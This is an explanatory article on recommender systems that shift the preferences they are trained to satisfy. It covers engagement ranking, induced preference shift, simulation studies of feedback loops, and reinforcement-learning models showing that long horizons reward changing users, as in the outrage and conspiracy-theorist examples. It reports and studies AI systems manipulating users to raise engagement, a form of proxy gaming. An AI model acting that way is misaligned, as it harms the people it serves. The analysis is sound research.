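# Recommender systems that change the preferences they are trained to satisfy

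## What recommenders optimize and what it means to change a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders fill social media feeds, arrange the homepages of streaming services and pick many of the songs, products and advertisements people come across online. Companies train most recommenders on engagement, meaning recorded responses such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, and usually judge a new version by whether it produces more engagement.

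What people see can also change what they want. A person who watches a few cooking videos may develop a taste for them, and the recommender will get more engagement from then on. That may be good for everyone, but it means a recommender can raise its score either by finding items its users already like or by changing what they like, and the engagement figures can look the same in both cases.

### From candidates to retraining

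A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely at every visit, so it selects recommendations in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual sequence. Candidate generation cuts billions of items to a small set with a fast, rough search. A more compute-intensive model then ranks that set by expected engagement, and a re-ranking step adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

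*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn ranks the posts in a member's feed. The software gathers candidate posts from several sources. For each post, a model then estimates the probabilities that the member will linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. A formula combines these probabilities into one score, using a weight for each action. The feed shows the posts in order of score, after applying some further business rules.

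X (2026) has published the same kind of formula for its "For You" feed. A post's score is the sum, over fifteen possible actions, of each action's predicted probability times its weight. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The weights can decide which of two posts ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. A more quarrelsome post, with a 5% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 0.4% of a block, scores 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.17 and ranks higher, although it is half as likely to be liked and four times as likely to be blocked. The formula only partly explains the ranking, because a trained model supplies the probabilities. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, says in the Leibniz Institute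 for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it looks because such a model now selects the posts.

The user's response feeds back into the system at several points. The quickest is the next request for recommendations, because the user's history is an input to the model. LinkedIn's newer ranker takes in up to 1,000 of the posts most recently shown to a member, along with the member's response to each. A click today can therefore alter tomorrow's feed even if the model itself doesn't change.

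Retraining is slower and changes the model for everyone. The platform logs what it showed and what people did, then trains on that log. LinkedIn trained its earlier ranker on three weeks of feed data and then updated it daily, and it also updates the newer one daily. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Disney+ engineers retrain the homepage ranker several times a week on hundreds of millions of examples. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, retrains almost continuously for its live-stream advertising. The system in *TAGR* (2026) trains on logs as they arrive and periodically copies the updated model to the servers that handle more than 400 million daily users.

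Companies also use engagement to decide which models to keep. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of its software to different users and compares the results. In such tests, LinkedIn's new ranker produced 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares than the old one, and it now serves most of the feed's traffic.

These logs record responses only to items the recommender displayed, so they don't show how a user would have responded to anything else. Companies also edit the logs before training. LinkedIn's pipeline keeps only about one in ten impressions that drew no click. Khokher and colleagues use random titles from the catalog as examples of what a person did not choose, partly because matching viewing records to display records required too many resources. A ranker trained this way has no separate information about titles that a viewer saw and passed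 over.

Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that companies optimize engagement because it keeps users over the long term. He added that this is not always bad for users, since a person who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Engagement data is also easy to collect. Schnabel and colleagues (2020) distinguish implicit feedback, which a system collects passively by recording clicks or scrolling, from explicit feedback, which requires users to make the effort of rating or labeling things. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort, but it gives users little say over which of their actions will steer what they see.

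### Five things a recommender might change

Saying that a recommender "changes people" can mean quite different things, and researchers easily shift from one meaning to another. The table distinguishes these meanings using the example of a person who reads news in a feed.

| What changes | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which articles and clips appear in the feed | The platform's record of what it displayed |
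| Behavior | Which ones the person opens, and for how long | The platform's record of actions |
| Beliefs and attitudes | Whether the person thinks crime is rising; how warmly they feel toward a party | Surveys, or inference from behavior |
| Preferences | How much the person values an outrage clip against a news report at that time | Inference from choices, using an assumed formula |
| Welfare | Whether the person's life goes better | Inference, plus a view about what is good for people |

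A server can directly record only exposure and behavior, by storing what it sends to a phone and what the phone sends back. Even this record is approximate, because a post can be on the screen while the user looks elsewhere. The other three concern the person, so a researcher has to ask about them or infer them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and an item as a list of the same length, *x*. The item's value to the user at that time is *u*ₜᵀ*x*, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Because nobody can observe *u*ₜ, they infer it by assuming a choice model, a formula that links a user's preferences to the probability of choosing each item on offer. Their simulations use the conditional logit model, in which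 the probability of choosing an item is proportional to *e* raised to β times its value, where β measures how consistently the user chooses what they value more.

A user's clicks can change substantially while their preferences stay the same. If a user values a news report at 6 and an outrage clip at 4, and β is 1, the model predicts that outrage clips will make up 12% of the user's choices when the feed offers five of each, and 55% when it offers nine outrage clips and one report. Someone who looked only at the clicks would think the user had acquired a taste for outrage, when only the exposure had changed. Taking account of what was on offer corrects this mistake if the formula is right, but it may not be. A person who values the two kinds of item 2 points apart and chooses carelessly (β of 0.5) makes exactly the same choices, on average, as one who values them 1 point apart and chooses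 more carefully (β of 1).

People also make mistakes, and records of their behavior don't show which actions were mistakes. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. An observer who assumed the player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Beliefs need to be distinguished from preferences because new information alone can change behavior. The 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* illustrates the distinction. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, they may well go on to watch its other videos. They have learned that the channel exists, but the click log can't show whether they now want different things given the same information.

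What recommenders optimize is even further from people's welfare than from their preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish that they didn't, a case that Ashton and Franklin (2022) use to introduce meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Recommending more such films satisfies the person's preference but may not do them good. More generally, Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani hold in *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, concludes in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms that want to serve what people value over the long term need data other than engagement, such as surveys. Surveys help, but they cannot provide a theory of what makes a life go well. Khosrowi and Beck (2026),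 in *Like It or Not*, observe that the usual defense of recommenders treats the satisfaction of preferences as welfare, and they argue that the defense fails.

People's preferences change anyway as they age, move, make friends or get bored. The recommender's own effect is called the induced preference shift, which is the difference between how a user's preferences evolve under that recommender and how they would have evolved under a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed. The size of the shift depends on the alternative, so a claim that a recommender changed a preference is incomplete unless it names one. A user can't experience both over the same period, so at least one side of the comparison is always an estimate.

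### Russell's statement of the problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the problem for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control. He wrote that algorithms that select content for social media typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argued that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to present items that the user likes to click on. The system can then show the more predictable user items that he or she is likely to click. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect, so the process would shift users toward more extreme views.

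A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose choices are easier to predict. If a person clicks on sports half the time and on politics half the time, with no sign beforehand of which it will be, the system gets a click on half its attempts whichever it shows. If that person comes to click on politics nine times in ten, showing politics gets a click on 90% of attempts. Predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, though, because a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable. Russell's later wording in *If We Succeed* is safer, describing the danger that a machine may gradually mold a person's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues suggest why some preferences would be easier to satisfy: the platform may have more content for them, or a strong taste for one kind of thing may produce more engagement than mild interest in many.

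Russell narrows the claim in an endnote to *Human Compatible*. A simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns to predict responses from past examples, may not have this effect unless it is part of a program of A/B tests. Algorithms that learn by trial and error from rewards will have it, he wrote, if they represent the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of interactions. The concern therefore depends on how a company trains and selects its recommender, and it is strongest for systems that optimize engagement over many steps. LinkedIn's ranker learns to predict responses from past examples, but its engineers choose between versions by A/B test, so by Russell's account it may have the effect.

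Russell also claimed that the effect was already under way and that its consequences included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He offered no measurements to support this claim, which is the weakest part of the passage. The forum poster quoted above accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that existing ones did. The poster reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be hard to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. That is reasonable, but it is a guess about relative sizes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledged that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice had yet to be measured.

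### Goodhart's law and a running example

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Applied to measurement, this means that a proxy (the quantity people measure) tends to stop tracking its target (what they want it to represent) once they optimize the proxy. Russell illustrates the law with the *US News & World Report* college rankings, which use faculty salaries to measure faculty quality. Colleges responded by raising salaries, which made pay a worse guide to quality.

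Engagement is also a proxy, and one thing it may measure is what users value. But a recommender can change what its users value, whereas raising a professor's salary does not change how good the professor is.

A news app fills each visit with either reporting or outrage clips. At first, a user values a reporting visit at 6 and an outrage visit at 4. The value of reporting never changes, but each outrage visit raises the value of the next outrage visit by 1, up to a ceiling of 9. Engagement is an exact proxy in this example because it equals the value the user places on each visit at the time. The user makes ten visits.

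| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| All outrage, by the user's values at the time | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 75 |
| All outrage, by the user's original values | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, and real tastes do not come on a scale like this. Carroll and colleagues used a similar pairing, sensationalized news and dry journalism, in the slides for their conference talk. Compared with showing the user only reporting, the induced shift after ten outrage visits is 5 points, because the user now values outrage at 9 and would otherwise still value it at 4.

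The bottom two rows describe the same ten visits to the same clips. The arithmetic doesn't determine which row to judge by, and Russell raises the same difficulty when he asks whether a machine should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of them. But the company's log contains only the first two rows, and it shows 75 for outrage and 60 for reporting.

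## How preferences can drift without any planning by the system

In the running example, the news app's user values a reporting visit at 6 and an outrage visit at 4, so a myopic policy, which maximizes only the next response, would start by showing reporting. If it never showed anything else, the value of an outrage visit would stay at 4. But a new item has no record of responses, so a platform has to show it to some people to learn how they react. Many recommenders also explore on purpose, meaning they sometimes show items that don't have the highest predicted response.

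Suppose the app tries outrage clips at visits 2, 5 and 8. The user values them at 4, 5 and 6 on those visits, and each clip raises the value of the next by 1, so the value is 7 after visit 8. At visit 9 the policy compares 7 for outrage with 6 for reporting and shows outrage. The value then climbs to 8 and to its ceiling of 9, and reporting never has the higher value again. Exposure changed the user's interest, which changed the user's responses, which in turn changed the exposure. The policy never calculated how a clip would affect later visits. The three trials even produced 3 fewer points of engagement than showing reporting each time would have.

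This assumes the app's estimates match the user's current values. An app that averaged the user's responses to outrage so far (4, 5 and 6) would estimate 5 and go back to reporting. It would need six trials, with an average of 6.5, before it switched to outrage.

Some researchers have recommended myopic policies to keep recommenders from manipulating their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a forerunner of the paper by Carroll and colleagues, warns that even myopic systems can induce systematic and undesirable shifts in users' preferences.

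### Interests that feed on themselves

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when a loop like this pushes an interest to an extreme. They represent a user's interest in an item at time *t* as a number, μₜ, which can be positive or negative and changes each time the user sees the item. In their simplest case,

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*

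where *k* sets how strongly the present interest feeds its own change and *b* is a constant push. If *k* is positive, the interest grows exponentially away from a balance point at −*b*/*k*. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, it settles at that point. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 10 after 24 showings, and a mild dislike of −1 becomes −10. With *k* = −0.1, both fade toward 0. The sign of *k* is a fact about the person, so in this model the recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that the user's psychology has already settled.

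Real interests also change by chance, and Jiang and colleagues prove two results for that case, both about an item that the user sees infinitely often. They call an interest weakly degenerate if it is certain to move arbitrarily far from its starting value, even if it keeps coming back. This requires little more than a threshold above which the interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. An ordinary random walk, equally likely to go up or down at each step, meets that condition, so weak degeneracy doesn't indicate a harmful loop. An interest is strongly degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value and stays away, and only this kind of degeneracy resembles the outrage example. It occurs if, in addition, no single change can exceed a fixed size and a sufficiently strong liking or dislike grows by at least some fixed amount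 per showing on average.

Their simulation has 100 items and shows the user five of them at each of 5,000 steps. A click moves the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and the lack of a click moves it the other way. For about half the items the amount is negative, so that clicking reduces interest. Jiang and colleagues compared several recommenders on how fast interests moved:

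- A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly, and always showed the top five, moved them faster than two standard learning algorithms that explore.
- Random selection moved them most slowly.
- Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks.

Better prediction therefore sped up the drift. A little random noise sped it up further, because the recommender happened to recommend items in which users' interest had more room to grow. Larger amounts slowed it.

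As a remedy, they favor exploring continuously and growing the pool of items at least in proportion to time, so that no single item comes up too often. In the simulation this stopped the drift for the exploring algorithms but not for the recommender with exact knowledge. The remedy also relies on their assumption that items are independent of one another. If a user's interest attaches to outrage clips in general, it carries over to the new ones a platform gets every day instead of starting afresh.

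### Drifting toward whatever is on offer

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop that independence. They describe the user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, *u*ₜ and *x*, as in the choice model of Carroll and colleagues. After the user consumes an item, the preferences become

*u*ₜ + η(*u*ₜᵀ*x*)*x*, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, so that *u*ₜᵀ*x* is positive, the preferences turn toward it. If the user dislikes it, they turn away. Because of the rescaling, tastes can change direction but can't grow without limit. Researchers who study opinions call this pattern biased assimilation.

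Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a recommender shows one item over and over, the user's preferences converge on that item, provided the user liked it at all to begin with. If *a*₀ is the initial liking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the liking *a*ₜ after *t* showings satisfies

1/*a*ₜ² − 1 = (1/*a*₀² − 1)/(1 + η)²ᵗ

With η = 0.1, a user's preference for an item rises from a mild 0.2 to 0.81 after 20 showings. A recommender needs almost no skill to do well here, because it only has to find one item the user likes at least slightly and keep showing it. Its total shortfall from perfect engagement then stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. High engagement at the end is therefore poor evidence that the recommender found what the user wanted at the start.

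Users can also gather around the items in the catalog instead of splitting into two camps. If the recommender shows each user only the item closest to their taste, that item pulls their preferences toward it, and the differences between users with similar tastes disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse and show that it is avoidable in their model. A random mix of items on different sides of a user's taste can hold the preferences close to where they began. This requires the recommender to know or infer the original preferences, the catalog to be rich enough to supply the mix, and the user to become less impressionable over time. If the user stays equally impressionable, each new item keeps shifting their preferences.

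### Replacing the psychology

Both models assume that liking something makes people like it more. Psychologists have documented that effect and others. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) writes three of these effects as formulas and runs each with the same recommenders.

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like what is familiar. One model moves a user's preferences *u* a fixed fraction *g* of the way toward each item *x* the user sees, liked or not: *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + *g*(*x* − *u*ₜ). Extensive evidence supports the effect, including a meta-analysis of some 200 studies, though much of it concerns meaningless stimuli such as characters in an unfamiliar script. In an experiment closer to product recommendation, people's ratings of how attractive product shapes were rose by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale with each showing.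 The gain fell to 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment. Here a user's preferences move toward an item that turns out better than the user's recent average and away from one that turns out worse. Curmei and colleagues concede that this is the hardest of the three to connect to recommenders, because conditioning experiments study behavior rather than preferences, and most of them used animals.

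Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings to a baseline, *ū*. Its formula, *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + *g*(*ū* − *u*ₜ), has no term for the item being consumed. Some of the evidence cited for hedonic adaptation looks more like satiation, in which people tire of a particular item. For example, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it.

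If a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted response, the mere exposure effect makes the user's preferences settle on one item. Conditioning makes them fluctuate. The user's enthusiasm grows until expectations catch up, then a small disappointment starts a decline into boredom, and eventually another interest takes over. Adaptation returns preferences to their baseline whatever the recommender does, and when Curmei and colleagues combined it with either of the other effects, preferences drifted less.

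Simplified versions of these rules also change the outcome of the news example. In each row below, the user has been getting reporting worth 6 and then sees three consecutive outrage clips.

| Assumed effect | What an outrage visit does to the value of outrage | Value after three visits | What the myopic policy shows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Adds 1 | 7 | Outrage, for good |
| Conditioning | Subtracts 1 if the visit was worth less than the recent average | 1 | Reporting |
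| Adaptation | Adds 1, then removes half of the distance from 4 | 4.9 | Reporting |
| Satiation | Subtracts 1 | 1 | Reporting |

Under the adaptation rule, the value of outrage can never exceed 5, so no amount of exploration makes the policy switch to it. Under conditioning, the outcome depends on the user's history. Someone used to visits worth 3 would find the first outrage clip better than expected and come to like outrage more. If satiation applied to reporting too, the policy would end up alternating between reporting and outrage.

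Curmei and colleagues, whose own formulas always keep preferences within bounds, criticize the model of Jiang and colleagues for implausibly predicting unlimited interest in one kind of content. The criticism is fair, but the concern remains, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results carry over to a bounded scale, where a degenerate interest moves toward the end of the scale instead of growing forever. How fast an interest changes, and whether anything counteracts that change, matter more than whether the scale is bounded.

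### A narrower estimate or a narrower interest

A feed can also narrow because the recommender's estimate of the user's interests has narrowed, even though the interests themselves have not. *Rabbit Holes and Taste Distortion* (2021) describes how recommendations may concentrate on a person's main interests while lesser ones shrink or vanish from the list. Someone who loves politics and quite likes gardening may stop seeing gardening posts, and then there are no gardening clicks to correct the estimate. One way to check whether the person's interests have narrowed too is to offer a broad selection again and see whether they click on a wide range of items.

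An early simulation shows how far users' behavior can converge even when their preferences don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated six kinds of recommender serving 100 users with fixed preferences. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and then again every round, on data that their own earlier recommendations had influenced. To measure convergence, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the share of items they had in common to the share they would have had under ideal recommendations.

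Chaney and colleagues assumed that users' preferences were fixed, so the changes they found were in behavior rather than preferences. When the recommenders were trained only once, users' behavior became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users' behavior more alike than their preferences warranted, and the effect grew with each cycle. Users had no corresponding gain in satisfaction, and those who received the worst recommendations tended to be the most homogenized.

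The distinction matters for the best-known corporate study of the subject. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modeled a recommender that keeps an estimate *û* of the user and gives each item the score *s* = *û*ᵀ*x*. It converts the score into a predicted probability of liking, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), and picks items at random with a preference for high scores. The user's true probability of liking the item is

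σ(*s*) + γ·α·*r*(*s*), with *r*(*s*) = 2.33·*s*·*e*^(−*s*²)

The last term is the drift, which is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how suggestible the user is, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. The recommender corrects its estimate upward, but the user's true probability depends on the new, higher score, so it exceeds the prediction again. The gap is only half a percentage point at a score of 2, but it never fully closes.

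Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary along every feature, the only resting point for the recommender's estimate *û* is zero on every feature, where it predicts neither liking nor disliking for anything. From any other start, *û* grows longer with every expected update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero, so likes and dislikes both grow stronger. In their simulations, users with some initial affinity for a rare category of problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalog.

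The proofs concern the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences. They imply something about the user only because the model ties the user's true preferences to that estimate. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causation wrong, because the estimate can change people only through what they are shown. To check for this problem in their own simulations, they gave the recommender direct access to the user's preferences. The patterns stayed broadly the same, so estimation errors were not producing them.

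Facebook also tested a remedy on its real video recommender. A classifier flagged videos as borderline nudity, which the platform's rules permit, and researchers found users for whom these made up more than 25% of the videos shown, averaged over a week. They multiplied the ranking scores of flagged videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and kept another 37,000 as a control group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

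The fall in exposure was expected, since the scores were cut by 90%. The rise in engagement means that the ranker had been showing these people more borderline video than was good even for engagement. But the researchers measured exposure and interactions, not preferences. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a post for general readers, suggests that a system may amplify interactions that don't reflect what users truly prefer, or that the preferences themselves may have drifted. The results fit both possibilities, because the treated users may have been losing an acquired taste for borderline video or may never have had much of one.

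### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making the population's less varied. Suppose one shopper buys two packs of tea, another buys two jars of jam, and a third buys two bars of soap. A recommender then suggests coffee to all three, and each buys it in place of one usual item. Each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but coffee accounts for half of all sales, whereas each product accounted for a third before.

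*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers based on real Amazon purchase histories. The feedback loop broadened the range of products individuals bought, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Some recommenders also made shoppers more alike, while others preserved their differences.

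The same group revised its interpretation a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated two years of Amazon shopping and listening on the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders that retrained monthly. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption spreads evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all of it.

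At the end of the two years, individuals generally spread their consumption more evenly at full adoption than without recommendations, clearly for music but only slightly for shopping. Collective demand on Amazon mostly became more concentrated; with one recommender, its Gini coefficient was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. The collective effect on Last.fm was mild. Within each simulation, however, individual diversity fell month after month at every adoption rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

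That conclusion goes too far, because diversity also fell in the test with zero adoption. Nobody follows recommendations in that case, so they can't have caused the decline. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which fills 40% of each user's options with that user's own past favorites and another 40% with whatever is popular. Recommendations generally made individual consumption more even than it was at the same date with zero adoption.

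Consumption can become more even without becoming more diverse. The coefficient that Barlacchi and colleagues use covers only the items a person has consumed, so ten purchases split equally between two products score the same as one purchase of each of ten products. They attribute one recommender's apparent gain on Last.fm to users redistributing their attention among music they already knew.

The results of opinion simulations depend just as much on their assumptions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, describe an earlier model with a single user and two articles, one at each extreme of a topic, in which recommendations made the user's opinion more extreme. Their own model has many users, who can like, dislike or ignore a video and can stop watching partway through, and it includes content with positions between the extremes. Populations that started out neutral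 became polarized more easily, but recommendations did not worsen the divisions in populations that were already polarized. Adding neutral content or letting popular videos go viral reduced polarization. The earlier model had no moderate articles to recommend, so its result may be due as much to the supply of articles as to the recommender.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, question a different assumption, that users consume whatever is recommended to them. In their model, reactive users compare their current opinion with their original one and click less when the gap exceeds a tolerance. If the recommendations and the opinions of friends are both far enough from the original opinion, the chance of clicking falls to zero and the recommender loses its direct influence, though it can still influence the user through friends. Clicking less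 protects people who notice the change and mind it, but people whose tastes have shifted gradually may do neither. The model also assumes a permanent pull toward the original opinion, which makes resistance easier.

### What assumed dynamics can establish

In all of this work, the researchers choose how much seeing an item once changes a user's preference, so the amount of drift depends on their assumptions. A proof or simulation can still refute a general claim. One example of lock-in under a myopic policy shows that avoiding long-term planning doesn't guarantee stable preferences. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, behavior converged while preferences stayed fixed, which shows that converging behavior doesn't prove converging tastes. Estimating how often such things happen to real users requires measurements of exposure on real platforms, or models of preference change learned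 from behavior.

Simulations can also test the measures that companies rely on. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that keeps pushing users' tastes along by showing only items that lie in the direction in which their estimated preferences have just moved. It did worse than a standard method when users' preferences were fixed. When preferences shifted through mere exposure, however, it beat that method on both engagement and the diversity of items consumed, because it led users through one taste after another. A company that judged its recommender by those two measures would have preferred the version that deliberately changed users' preferences.

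The psychological formulas make different predictions about data that platforms already hold. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady even as the recommended content changes, while under conditioning the ratings should rise and fall in cycles. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, which may mean that their conditioning formula is wrong or that nobody has studied people under this kind of repeated stimulus. They tested neither prediction on a working recommender, and they caution that their formulas need such a test before anyone uses them to model one.

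## Why planning ahead can reward changing the user

The myopic news app switched to outrage only after three chance trials, but an app that plans ahead can switch without them. Showing outrage on the first visit earns 4 instead of 6, but it increases what the app earns the next time it shows outrage. A policy that maximizes total earnings over many visits counts both effects.

| Visits planned for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
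|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all reporting | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 60 |
| Total for all outrage | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 30 | 39 | 48 | 75 |

Changing the user by showing outrage does worse than showing reporting over four or fewer visits, equally well over five, and better over six or more. Mixing the two never helps, because the first few outrage visits lose more reward than they gain and only the later ones make up for it.

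Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system to maximize totals like these. An agent (the learning program) observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, after which the state changes. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), defined by the states, the actions, the probability of each change of state and the reward for it. For a recommender, the state is usually the user's recent history, the action is the item shown and the reward is engagement.

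Many methods estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. With six visits left in the news app, *Q* is 39 for outrage and 36 for reporting. The agent can learn this without a concept of taste, as long as it detects that visits with high engagement tend to follow a history full of outrage clips.

Designers usually also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A γ of 0 makes the agent myopic. If the news reader never stops visiting, showing outrage earns a higher discounted total than showing reporting once γ exceeds about 0.71. An agent with a γ of 0.5 would therefore keep showing reporting, while one with a γ of 0.9 would show outrage.

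### A model in which the judge can change

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. It can include the reader's tastes in the state, but it has no notation for how the reader who valued outrage at 4 would judge the later visits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that does, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), written ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩. *S* and *A* are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's judgments, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. *T* gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the same event can be worth 4 to a person now and 9 to the same person later.

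The model leaves open whose judgment should count. Of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, the one closest to a recommender's is real-time reward, in which the person's cognitive state at each step judges that step:

Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement maximizes this sum whether or not anyone chose it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In the news example, this sum is 75 for outrage over ten visits.

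The paper's main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob rates the content at −100, but once influenced he rates more of it at +100. If doing nothing earns 10 per step, as in another of the paper's examples with the same mathematical structure, then constant exposure earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for doing nothing. Over three or more steps, the highest-earning policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although in his natural state he would never want to see such content, even if he were to become a believer.

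In the matching example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she does once she is energized. Many people would approve of this nudge but not of what happens to Bob, even though both examples use the same numbers. The model can therefore be used to identify when changing a person raises the score, but not whether the change is bad.

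Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's numbers are right, judging his conversion best overall requires putting the ratings of two different versions of him on one scale. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are valid, but a recommender adds up the ratings regardless. It may even undercount the harm, because Bob's horror at a first conspiracy video could appear in the log only as a missing click.

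### The horizon theorem

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences the person if their cognitive state develops differently than it would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an objective can create an incentive even if no agent represents the change as a goal. A feed has no obvious way of doing nothing, so a recommender's influence has to be measured against a stated alternative, as an induced preference shift is.

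Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a long enough horizon is certain to create an incentive for influence. It applies to a finite DR-MDP with two cognitive states:

- The person starts in the original state, and moves to the other only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person can never change back.

Suppose some policy could earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than the best average any policy could earn while leaving the person unchanged. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person.

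The proof compares a one-time loss of engagement with a gain that accumulates. Suppose that changing the person loses *C* in engagement, and every step afterward brings in *g* more than before. The net gain after *h* steps is *gh* − *C*, which is positive once *h* exceeds *C*/*g*. If the change lost 100 clicks and then added one click every ten steps, it would break even after 1,000 steps. However large the initial loss is, its effect on average engagement per step shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

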